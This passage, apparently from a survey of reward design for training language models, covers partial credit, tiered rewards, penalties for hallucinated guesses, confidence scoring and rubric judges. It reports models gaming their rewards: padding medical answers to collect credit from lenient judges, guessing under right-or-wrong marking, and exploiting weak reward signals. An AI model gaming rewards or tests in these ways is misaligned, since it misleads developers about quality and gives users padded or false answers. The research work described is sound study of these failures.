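They concluded that they didn't need partial credit. With Fortran and OCaml, the model received no reward for the first several steps but still learned both languages, and they report that an initial success rate as low as 0.09 per cent was enough. They gave the model 32 attempts at each problem. If all the problems had been equally hard, about one in 35 of these batches would have contained a success, and the model could learn from that batch.

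### Why mediocre answers can be a trap

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain how partial credit can hold a model back even when the result wouldn't be considered cheating. In their simplified model of training, the push towards an answer is its current probability multiplied by its reward minus the average reward. A common answer with a fairly good reward can therefore get a much stronger push than a rare answer with the best reward.

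Suppose a model gives the right answer 1 per cent of the time, a mediocre one 10 per cent of the time and a bad one otherwise. The rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1, so the average is −0.8.

| | Push on the right answer | Push on the mediocre answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mediocre answer earns 0.8 | 0.01 × 1.8 = 0.018 | 0.10 × 1.6 = 0.16 |
| Mediocre answer earns −1 | 0.01 × 1.98 = 0.020 | 0.10 × (−0.02) = −0.002 |

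In the first row, training pushes the mediocre answer up almost nine times as hard as the right one. As the mediocre answer becomes more common, the average reward approaches 0.8, which leaves the right answer with an advantage of only 0.2 and an even smaller probability. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay in learning the right answer can be arbitrarily long if that answer is rare enough at the start. Wrongly scoring the mediocre answer as bad removes the delay.

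The proof assumes a single question whose answers have nothing in common, so learning one doesn't make another more likely. If the mediocre answer resembles the right one, practising it can make the right one more likely, and the trap may disappear.

Shang and colleagues gave a small Qwen model requests with two conditions attached, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward was 0.5 for each condition the response met, and the other was 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. When one condition was much easier for the untrained model, training with partial credit could result in a model that met only that one, but with the all-or-nothing reward the model learned to meet both. When the conditions were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work.

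Yet unequal starting probabilities don't always favour the all-or-nothing reward. Shang and colleagues also report cases where the model quickly learned both conditions with partial credit but failed to learn them without it. Unequal probabilities are therefore a warning sign, but a developer would still have to try both rewards.

### Partial credit that rises steeply

*RefineRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer success for partial credit. The researchers trained models to solve competitive programming problems and to improve their own earlier attempts. Each program goes through its tests in order and stops at the first failure. The reward is (k/n)², where k is the number of tests passed and n is the total number of tests.

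| Tests passed before the first failure, out of 20 | All or nothing | Straight line | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 19 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the squared rule, passing the first test earns 0.0025 points and passing the last earns 0.0975, 39 times as much. A model therefore gets almost nothing for writing the answers to a few early tests into its program, but gets a much larger reward for fixing the last mistake in a nearly correct program.

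Stopping at the first failure also reduces the reward for guessing. Suppose each of the 20 tests has the answer "yes" or "no", in random order. A program that always prints "no" passes about ten of them, so a rule that squared the share of all tests passed would give it about a quarter of a point. On average, it passes only one test before its first failure and gets less than 0.01 points under the rule in RefineRL.

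Fu and colleagues compared three rewards on the same training problems, using a Qwen model about the same size as the one in *Agnostics*.

| Reward | LiveCodeBench, 167 problems | LiveCodeBench, 175 later problems |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.7% | 55.2% |
| All or nothing | 64.2% | 55.4% |
| Straight line | 68.2% | 59.9% |
| Squared | 70.4% | 61.6% |

Both kinds of partial credit clearly helped. The squared rule beat the straight-line rule by the equivalent of three or four problems in each set, so the evidence for squaring in particular is weaker.

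The two studies of programming reach opposite conclusions about partial credit, but they rewarded different things. A program that prints "0" runs without errors but has nothing in common with a solution, so a reward for running leads the model away from solving the problem. A program that passes 19 of 20 tests, however, may need only one correction. This fits Shang and colleagues' finding about answers that resemble each other. The models also differed. The one in RefineRL could already solve most of the test problems, so there were few where its only options were a hopeless attempt or a trick.

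### How far apart should tiers be?

Designers of tiered rewards often choose the amounts by intuition. *Tiered Reward* (Zhou, Raman and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule for setting the gaps between the amounts in tasks where an agent has to reach good states and avoid bad ones.

A robot can earn more reward by jumping into lava than by walking to its goal, even when the rewards follow the order that seems natural, with lava lowest and the goal highest. In the simplest case, the robot crosses a grid, and its run ends when it enters the lava or the goal. Suppose the reward is −1 for lava, −0.9 for each step on any other square and 0 for the goal, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the lava is one step away and the goal is five, the robot's total discounted reward is −1.8 for entering the lava and about −3.7 for walking to the goal.

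To prevent this, Zhou and colleagues require that

r(lava) < r / (1 − γ) < r(goal)

The middle term is the value of wandering on the background for ever. With γ at 0.9, it is ten times the reward for one step, or −9 in this example. Lava is worth −1, which is better than −9, so the schedule fails the test. If background steps earn 0 and the goal earns 0.5, the schedule passes. The researchers also drew 1,000 schedules at random, requiring only that lava rank below background and background below the goal. About 90 per cent of them led to poor policies on their grid.

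With more than three tiers, they set the top reward at or below zero and require each tier's reward to be less than the reward of the tier above divided by 1 − γ. For six tiers and γ at 0.9, the rewards from top to bottom could be 0, −0.1, −1.1, −11.1, −111.1 and −1,111.1. Each lower tier is so much worse that the robot always gains by climbing sooner and never gains by falling back to collect a reward again.

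Such large gaps cause trouble in practice because many training methods work best with rewards between −1 and 0, and rescaling the numbers above to fit that range gives the best tiers almost identical rewards. On a task that involved finding the openings between four rooms, training was fastest with five tiers and slower with more.

Zhou and colleagues prove that for the lava grid and similar tasks, any schedule that satisfies the condition leads to a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning one that no other policy dominates. One policy dominates another if, at every moment, it is at least as likely to have reached the goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, and at some moment it is strictly better on at least one of these.

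This guarantee rules out foolish policies but doesn't settle trade-offs. Suppose one route reaches the goal 90 per cent of the time and ends in lava 10 per cent of the time, while another reaches the goal 70 per cent of the time and ends in lava 1 per cent of the time. Neither dominates, so the guarantee allows both, and which one the robot takes depends on the exact rewards. The guarantee even allows the robot to stand still for ever if every route to the goal carries some risk of lava.

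The condition also requires someone to sort the states into tiers beforehand. This is easy when the stages are collecting a key, opening a door and reaching an exit, but much harder for an essay or a mathematical proof, where most of the difficulty is deciding which tier the work belongs to.

In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the robot generally learned faster with tiered rewards than with a penalty of 1 point per step, partly because the tiers gave it more information about the task. They also tried the tiers as potentials in the 1999 rule. On a grid where the robot had to collect four flags in order, it then learned far more slowly than with the plain penalty. Because the potentials were negative, the robot received a small reward for every step it stayed in the same tier, like the rider who stood still at A. The best policy was unchanged, but the early rewards gave the robot little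 reason to explore.

### Penalties with no reward for success

A schedule that only takes points away can teach a policy to do nothing. For example, a museum might train a robot to clean fossils by deducting a point for each scratch and giving nothing for a clean fossil. If the robot makes two scratches per fossil on average, it loses an average of 2 points for each fossil it cleans and none for those it leaves alone. The best policy is then never to touch a fossil, and more training would only reinforce that. A reward of more than 2 points for each cleaned fossil would make cleaning worthwhile.

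The Clip rule is a penalty of this kind because the best score a step can get is zero. If it were used alone, an empty response would score as high as a perfect solution. Gao and colleagues always combined it with a reward for correct answers, which an empty response can't earn.

Penalties alone can still work if doing nothing is also penalized. Zhou and colleagues' tiered rewards are all zero or negative, yet their robots learned to reach the goal because every step spent anywhere else lost them points. The museum could do the same by deducting points for each hour that a fossil stays dirty. The deductions would have to outweigh the penalty for scratches, or the robot would still leave the fossil alone.

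## Training experiments: right-or-wrong marking and guessing

Developers often mark a model's answer to a factual question 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. They usually also give 0 for an abstention, such as "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this marking rewards models for hallucinating, which means making plausible but false statements. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

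Kalai and colleagues prove that under right-or-wrong marking, some guess always has a higher expected mark than abstaining. One of the possible answers must be right, so at least one has a chance above zero of earning the mark. A wrong guess loses no marks, just as a failed report to a bug bounty with no deposit loses no money. If the answer is a day of the year, for example, a model that guesses at random earns an average of 1/365 of a mark, and a model that abstains earns nothing.

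Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly without guessing. One abstains on the remaining 400 and scores 60 per cent. The other guesses on all 400, gets 40 right and scores 64 per cent, but also gives 360 false answers. A developer who compares only accuracy will prefer the model that guesses.

This happens with real models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. Yet o4-mini gets more than three quarters of its answers wrong, while GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

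Some false answers originate before marking, when models first learn to predict text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage produces errors about facts that follow no pattern, even if the text contains no mistakes. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a model at this stage should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain on those questions, but right-or-wrong marking doesn't reward abstaining.

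### How common tests mark "I don't know"

The 2025 paper surveys ten widely used tests of language models. Nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. They include the multiple-choice exams MMLU-Pro and GPQA, and SWE-bench, in which models fix faults in software. The exception is WildBench, in which another model scores replies to real users from 1 to 10. Its guidelines give 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some false statements and only 3 or 4 to one that doesn't help the user, so "I don't know" may still score less than a partly false answer.

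The survey covers prominent tests and leaves out hundreds of others, some of which reward abstention. Developers use these tests to compare finished models, so the survey does not show what rewards they use in training. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests still matter because developers choose data and training methods that raise scores on them.

The 2026 paper shows how measuring accuracy can count against a useful safeguard. Four models answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if their two answers disagreed. The published scores imply that this reduced GPT-5's wrong answers from 44 to 14 per cent of the questions. Its right answers also fell, from 49 to 42 per cent, so a ranking by accuracy would place the safer version lower. If each wrong answer lost a point, the safeguard would raise GPT-5's score from 5 to 28 out of 100. Accuracy fell and the score with penalties rose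 for all four models.

### A penalty that sets the threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. A model with probability p of being right earns an average of

p − (1 − p)L

if it answers. This is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L). A developer who wants the model to answer only when it is more than t sure therefore sets L/(1 + L) equal to t, which gives

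L = t/(1 − t)

The table applies this penalty to a model that is 60 per cent sure of its answer.

| Required confidence t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong marking) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.0 | Abstain |

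(The 2025 paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which is a slip, since a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds. The 2026 paper gives 3.)

Giving a reward of t for an abstention and nothing for a wrong answer leads to the same choices. At a threshold of 0.75, the model would receive a guaranteed 0.75 for abstaining and an average of 0.6 for answering.

No single threshold suits every use. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. They propose that test-setters state the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, as the instructions for some human exams do, so that a model can guess freely when the penalty is low and hold back when it is high.

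### Three marks in place of two

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested in *TruthRL* whether changing the training reward changes how often models guess. They trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with two rewards. The right-or-wrong reward gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. The three-level reward gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50 per cent for answering.

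The training method compares several replies to the same question. Suppose a model abstains twice and gives six wrong answers. With the right-or-wrong reward, all eight replies score −1, so training favours none of them. With the three-level reward, a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. The average is then −0.75, and training makes abstention more likely because it scores above average. If five of the six answers had been right, the average would be 0.5 and training would make abstention less likely.

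The table shows the results averaged over four sets of factual questions. Each cell gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. In half the tests, the models also received documents found by a search.

| Model | Before training | Right-or-wrong reward | Three-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no documents | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 |
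| Llama, with documents | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |
| Qwen, no documents | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9 | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8 | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 |
| Qwen, with documents | 38.6 / 46.5 / 14.9 | 47.9 / 50.1 / 2.0 | 37.6 / 14.6 / 47.8 |

As the theory predicts, the right-or-wrong reward raised accuracy and almost eliminated abstention, and in three of the four cases the models also gave more wrong answers than before training. Llama with documents gave 7.8 fewer right answers per hundred questions with the three-level reward than with the right-or-wrong reward, but 28.9 fewer wrong ones.

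The models don't seem to have abstained too often for a threshold of 50 per cent. Qwen without documents abstained on 68.5 per cent of questions and scored 10 points lower in accuracy than the version that nearly always answered. So it would probably have been right on only about 15 per cent of the questions it declined.

An older method made the models much more cautious. Wei and colleagues asked the untrained models each training question 256 times, then used examples to teach them to say "I don't know" to the questions they had never got right. Without documents, Qwen then answered only 9.8 per cent of questions correctly, about half as many as with the three-level reward, and its error rate was only slightly lower.

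Both models abstained more often, but on MuSiQue, the hardest of the four sets, they still gave more wrong answers than right ones, with or without documents. They would have scored slightly higher on this set by abstaining every time.

### When the penalty is too high

A high penalty can train a model to abstain on questions it could answer. Suppose a model has 95 per cent confidence in half its answers and 25 per cent in the others. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9, and abstaining scores 0. A high-confidence answer then earns an average of 0.5 points, and a low-confidence one loses 6.5. Answering everything loses an average of 3 points per question. The best policy is to give only the high-confidence answers, which earns an average of 0.25 points per question.

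But training may make all answers less likely before the model learns to tell the two kinds of question apart. Once the model abstains every time, it never earns the reward for a right answer, so training can't reinforce answering. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) cites a study by Che and colleagues in which models collapsed in this way. The robot that avoids scratching fossils by never touching them fails similarly, except that here the schedule does reward success.

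Always abstaining is also hard to beat when errors carry a large penalty. In an early experiment described in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained three models either with right-or-wrong marks or with a penalty that depended on the required confidence. They then tested the models at confidence thresholds (t) of 0.6 and 0.8 on 2,000 new questions from each of two sets. A right answer earned 1 − t, a wrong answer lost t, and an abstention earned nothing. This is the earlier schedule with every score multiplied by 1 − t.

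| Model | TriviaQA, right-or-wrong reward | TriviaQA, graded reward | NQ-Open, right-or-wrong reward | NQ-Open, graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | −0.136 | −0.004 | −0.186 | −0.004 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | −0.371 | −0.034 | −0.498 | −0.043 |
| Qwen3 14B | −0.133 | +0.034 | −0.347 | −0.037 |

The graded reward removed most of the damage from guessing in every case, but in five of the six, a program that always printed "I don't know" would have scored higher than the trained model.

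### Rewarding honest confidence

A model could instead give its best answer with the probability that the answer is right, and let the user decide whether that is good enough. The reward then has to be highest, on average, when the model states the probability it actually assigns. A scoring rule with this property is called proper.

The squared-error score, also called the Brier score, has this property. If a model states probability q, it loses (1 − q)² when the answer is right and q² when it is wrong. If its real chance of being right is p, the average loss is

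p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model can't change the last term by stating a different probability. The first term is smallest, at zero, when q equals p.

A linear loss, 1 − q for a right answer and q for a wrong one, rewards a model for exaggerating its confidence. The table compares the two for a model that is really 60 per cent sure.

| Stated confidence | Average squared loss | Average straight-line loss |
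|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The squared score is not enough by itself, because a model could give an absurd answer, state a confidence of 0 per cent and lose nothing. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore proposed a method called RLCR, which adds a proper scoring rule to the usual reward for a right answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and the model also loses the squared error, an honest model earns an average of

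p − p(1 − p) = p²

An answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right then earns 0.36, while an absurd one earns nothing. The model therefore does best by giving its most likely answer and honestly reporting how likely that answer is to be right. It still gains slightly by guessing when it is only 10 per cent sure, but it has to give its confidence as 10 per cent.

A model can get a good squared-error score without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model is right on 30 per cent of questions. If it reports 100 per cent confidence every time, its average loss is 0.70. If it reports 30 per cent every time, its loss falls to 0.21, but a user learns nothing about which answers to trust.

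Moon ran into almost the same problem when training OLMo 3 7B, an open model, to state its confidence. The training used examples of estimated probabilities and no reward. Two of the three trained versions gave a confidence of 29 per cent for at least 98.9 per cent of answers. Their squared error improved greatly, but their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much less well than the estimates they had learned from. With Qwen2.5 7B, the same training produced 14 different levels of confidence, and showing only the answers above 75 per cent scored better than always abstaining.

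### Stating the rule in the prompt

Putting the rule in the prompt would take less compute than training a model, but it works only if the model follows the rule. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters each, on 500 short factual questions. The prompts stated how much an abstention would earn and told the model to abstain if its confidence was below t. Half of the prompts added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

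| Average share of questions on which models abstained | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line had a much larger effect than the threshold. Without the line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 made the models abstain slightly less, the opposite of what the rule requires. A reader who saw only the 91 per cent abstention rate at 0.75 could wrongly conclude that the models were following the rule.

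Moon also checked whether the models simply didn't know how likely they were to be right. In this test, the prompt showed a model its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But on ordinary questions with the extra line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention rates by only 3.4 and 2.6 percentage points.

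More capable models respond better to the rule, though still not well. In the 2026 study by Kalai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, each gave so many wrong answers that it would have scored higher by always abstaining. These models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Models have some internal signal of how confident they are. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) compared the internal activity of Google's Gemma 3 27B on questions where its confidence was high and low. Adding the difference to the model's activity on new questions made it abstain less, and subtracting it made the model abstain more.

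They also told models to choose an answer, rate their confidence in it and abstain if that confidence fell below a stated threshold. Moon notes that larger models abstained more as the threshold rose, but that GPT-4o abstained on 47 per cent of questions even when the threshold was 10 per cent. The questions had four options, so a blind guess would be right 25 per cent of the time, and a model that followed the rule with sensible confidence estimates would never have abstained at that threshold.

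### Training a model to follow the rule

Moon next trained OLMo 3 on examples that showed when to answer at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The trained model answered 31 per cent of questions at 0.5 but only 17 per cent at 0.3, although it should have answered more at the lower threshold. Training at four thresholds fixed this, and the model then answered 64 per cent of questions at 0.3, 27 per cent at 0.5 and 5 per cent at 0.75.

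Both versions were sensitive to prompt wording. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made them answer about 93 per cent of questions at a threshold of 0.75. Qwen2.5 7B did better with the two-threshold training, and at 0.75, a threshold not used in its training, it scored higher than it would have by always abstaining. However, Moon trained this model only once.

It may be easier to train a separate model for each penalty than one model for all of them. Moon cites *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi et al., 2025), which reports experiments on a method called reinforced hesitation. A single model given the penalty in its prompt responded only weakly to it. Models that were each trained for one penalty did better at high penalties than a separate filter that removed low-confidence answers.

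Terven and colleagues compared training with filtering in their main experiment, using Qwen3 14B. They trained the model by reinforcement learning on 504 questions at thresholds of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9, and tested it at 0.65 and 0.85. In one version the penalty for an error matched the threshold in the prompt, and in another it was always the penalty for 0.75. For the filtering, they left the original model unchanged and trained a second copy as a selector, which estimated how likely each of the original's answers was to be right and hid those below the threshold.

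| Method | TriviaQA questions answered | Share of those answers wrong | Score on TriviaQA | Score on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model with the threshold in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Reward with a matching penalty | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | −0.023 |
| Reward with a fixed penalty | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.027 | −0.077 |
| Filter using the original model's own confidence | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | −0.031 |
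| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | −0.012 |
| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

The matching penalty did better than the fixed one on average, but the difference varied so much between three training runs that it could be due to chance. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share of questions answered by only about 2 percentage points with either reward, even the matching penalty.

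Terven and colleagues point to one possible reason. Suppose a model attempts a question eight times and never abstains. At a threshold of 0.6, a right answer scores 0.4 and a wrong one scores −0.6. At 0.9, the scores are 0.1 and −0.9. A right answer is worth 1 point more than a wrong one in both cases, so the threshold has no effect when training compares the eight attempts with each other. It matters only if the model abstains on some attempts at a question and answers on others.

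The selector gave the best results on TriviaQA, and its three training runs took 1.9 hours, compared with 23.7 hours for 12 runs of reinforcement learning. But it was trained on TriviaQA questions, and on NQ-Open it did slightly worse than always abstaining. Moon found a similar weakness in a confidence filter. When he adjusted it using TriviaQA and applied it to another set of questions at a threshold of 0.75, it let through enough wrong answers to score worse than always abstaining.

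Errors in marking can also make a model too cautious. Terven and colleagues used a program that accepted an answer only if it matched a listed wording. A reviewer checked 62 replies that the program had marked wrong and found that 40 were right. The sample was not random, so it does not give the overall error rate. If a program rejects one right answer in ten, a model that is 90 per cent sure of its answer has only an 81 per cent chance of being marked right. With a threshold of 0.85, it would learn to withhold an answer that it should give.

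## Training experiments: checklist scores and rewarded cheating

A program can check whether a birthday is correct, but not whether advice to a parent whose baby has a fever is good. For open questions like this, many developers use a rubric, a checklist of weighted criteria that usually differs from question to question. A second model, the judge, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Shan and Shao (2026) write in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that one advantage of rubrics over a single score for overall quality is that people can read the criteria and see why an answer scored well.

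### How easy criteria make up for a critical one

Some criteria describe things an answer should contain and have positive weights. Others describe faults and have negative weights. Let wₖ be the weight of criterion k, and let gₖ be 1 if the judge finds that the description fits the answer and 0 if not. A common form of the reward is

R = [Σ₊ wₖgₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ)] / Σ|wₖ|

Here Σ₊ sums over the criteria with positive weights and Σ₋ over those with negative weights. An answer earns points for each good feature it has and each fault it avoids, and the total runs from 0 to 1.

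Suppose someone tells a model that they have chest pain spreading down one arm. One answer says only "Call an ambulance now", and another is a long leaflet that never mentions an ambulance.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Leaflet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the person to call an ambulance | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Names three possible causes | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Lists warning signs | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Recommends seeing a doctor afterwards | 3 | 0 | 3 |
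| States something false | −5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reward | | 10/20 = 0.50 | 15/20 = 0.75 |

The leaflet scores higher although it leaves out the only advice that matters. If it also contained a false statement, it would still tie with the short answer. Giving the ambulance criterion a weight above 10 would fix this example, but that is more than the other three positive criteria combined, and some medical rubrics have about thirty criteria.

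### Judges that give credit for missing content

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions. The judge was the cheap GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the more accurate, more expensive GPT-OSS-120B in others. Three stronger models from different companies checked the results but were not used in training.

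Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the model had newly earned credit for. With the cheap judge, the share of this credit that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine. With the better judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. Often the judge gave credit when an answer met only one of a criterion's two requirements, or it inferred something the answer didn't state. Larger Qwen models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the cheap judge in the same way.

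In *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026), a judge gave an answer credit for asking where a patient lived, when it had only remarked that guidelines differ between regions. To see how common such errors were, the researchers took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and used another model to delete whatever the criterion required. As judges, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82 per cent of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 70 per cent.

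Fan and Yoon now have the judge give each criterion three scores, and count only the lowest: whether the answer meets the criterion, whether the required content is there, and whether evidence supports it. They report gains of 6 to 20 percentage points on PubMedQA, a test about medical research, and about 3 points on a harder set of medical questions. But their method also revises the rubrics and adds a separate reward for including relevant facts, so these gains don't show how much the stricter scoring contributes.

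### Better judging, worse answers

The better judge roughly halved the loss of overall quality in medicine and cut it by about four fifths in science, even though Gans and Kominers showed for wages that a cleaner measure can encourage gaming. Some loss remained because the rubrics were partly at fault.

Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three stronger models to compare answers from the untrained medical model and the one trained with the better judge. With the rubric, these models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of questions, but without it they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 per cent. The table gives their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

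| | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90 per cent of the weight in these rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, such as three symptoms or advice to see a doctor, and less than 9 per cent rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. The imbalance is understandable because someone writing a rubric can list the facts a good answer should mention, but not every way an answer could be false, padded or irrelevant.

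Under such a rubric, adding a sentence to an answer may earn points and will seldom lose any. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The model met 42.5 per cent of the criteria about content, up from 27.6 per cent, with the largest gain on safety disclaimers. It met 49.6 per cent of the criteria about avoiding faults, down from 51.6 per cent.

Longer answers made more claims and more false ones, but not necessarily a larger share of false ones. An answer with one error in 10 claims has the same error rate as a longer answer with three errors in 30. Under the judges' instructions, however, an answer scored 5 for one or two errors and 3 for three or four. The longer answer's lower score is fair because a patient has reason to prefer the answer with one error, but the score applies to the whole answer, not to each statement.

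The judges were also instructed to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer, which probably explains some of the 78.4 per cent. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, the same trained model lost only 0.24 points overall. Mahmoud and colleagues trained one model per setting and describe the link from rubric weights to long answers as a correlation.

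### Scoring criteria in groups

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to summing the criteria. Before any training, its researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless rewording changed it.

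They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. When asked about a baby with a fever, the model trained on summed criteria wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case. One criterion was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in text.

Their remedy groups related criteria and awards a group's points only if the answer meets all of them. In the chest pain example, one group might contain the ambulance, the warning signs and the later visit to a doctor, for 11 points. The other would contain the causes and the absence of false statements, for 9. The leaflet's reward falls from 0.75 to 0.45, and adding the sentence about the ambulance now raises it by 0.55 instead of 0.25. But the short answer scores nothing because it completes neither group, so the leaflet still scores higher.

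The method also rewrites each group as a single description with a failure clause, which cancels the group's points if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. The next table compares several rewards. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's rubrics for individual questions. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that doctors had agreed on and that were not used in training.

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
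|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Criteria added up, with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Criteria added up, with answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Rewritten groups with partial credit | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |

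Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered just under a third of the lost appropriateness and also raised coverage. Shorter answers and different weights did almost nothing. The all-or-nothing rule doesn't seem to explain the improvement, since partial credit for each group worked as well, and so did asking the judge for one overall score. None of these three versions rewards any criterion separately. A developer could therefore start with the overall score, which needs no grouping.

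None of these rewards restored appropriateness to its starting level. The groups' points are still added together, so extra material still raises the score, and answers under the full method averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training. The groups only have to be written once, but the researchers did not measure whether judging them costs more.

A simpler method did better in medicine. Training the model to imitate example answers supplied with the rubrics raised appropriateness to 66.3 and coverage to about 35. But it lowered scores by 5 to 6 points on two multiple-choice exams, one medical and one scientific, and an 8-billion-parameter model lost 12 points on the scientific exam. Imitation also requires someone to supply good answers.

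With summed criteria, appropriateness fell by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in general dialogue, but rose by 16 in creative writing. The researchers have no firm explanation for the rise.

### Hiding criteria and adding penalties

Some criteria, such as "well organized", appear in the rubrics for many questions, so a model can earn those points repeatedly by opening every answer with a tidy list. In *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the reward ignores a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each training step. All the answers to a question in that step are scored on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison between them is still fair.

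Yang and colleagues show that, averaged over many steps, hiding criteria only shrinks the differences between answers' scores, and their training method rescales those differences anyway. Any benefit must therefore come from the randomness. Their intuition, which they don't claim to have proved, is that the randomness disturbs a trick that satisfies one criterion more than it disturbs a general improvement that satisfies many.

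Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria reward the same habit and each has a 50 per cent chance of being hidden, all three are hidden only 12.5 per cent of the time. Hiding similar criteria as a group worked better. Hiding 60 per cent of the criteria did slightly worse than hiding none, perhaps because too little of the rubric was left.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) revise the reward during training. Their reward came from a model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, not from a rubric, so the result may not carry over to checklists. Every five steps, another model reads 32 recent answers, looks for habits that the reward seems to favour, and writes at most one new penalty. A judge checks every answer against the current list of penalties, and each match subtracts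 half a point.

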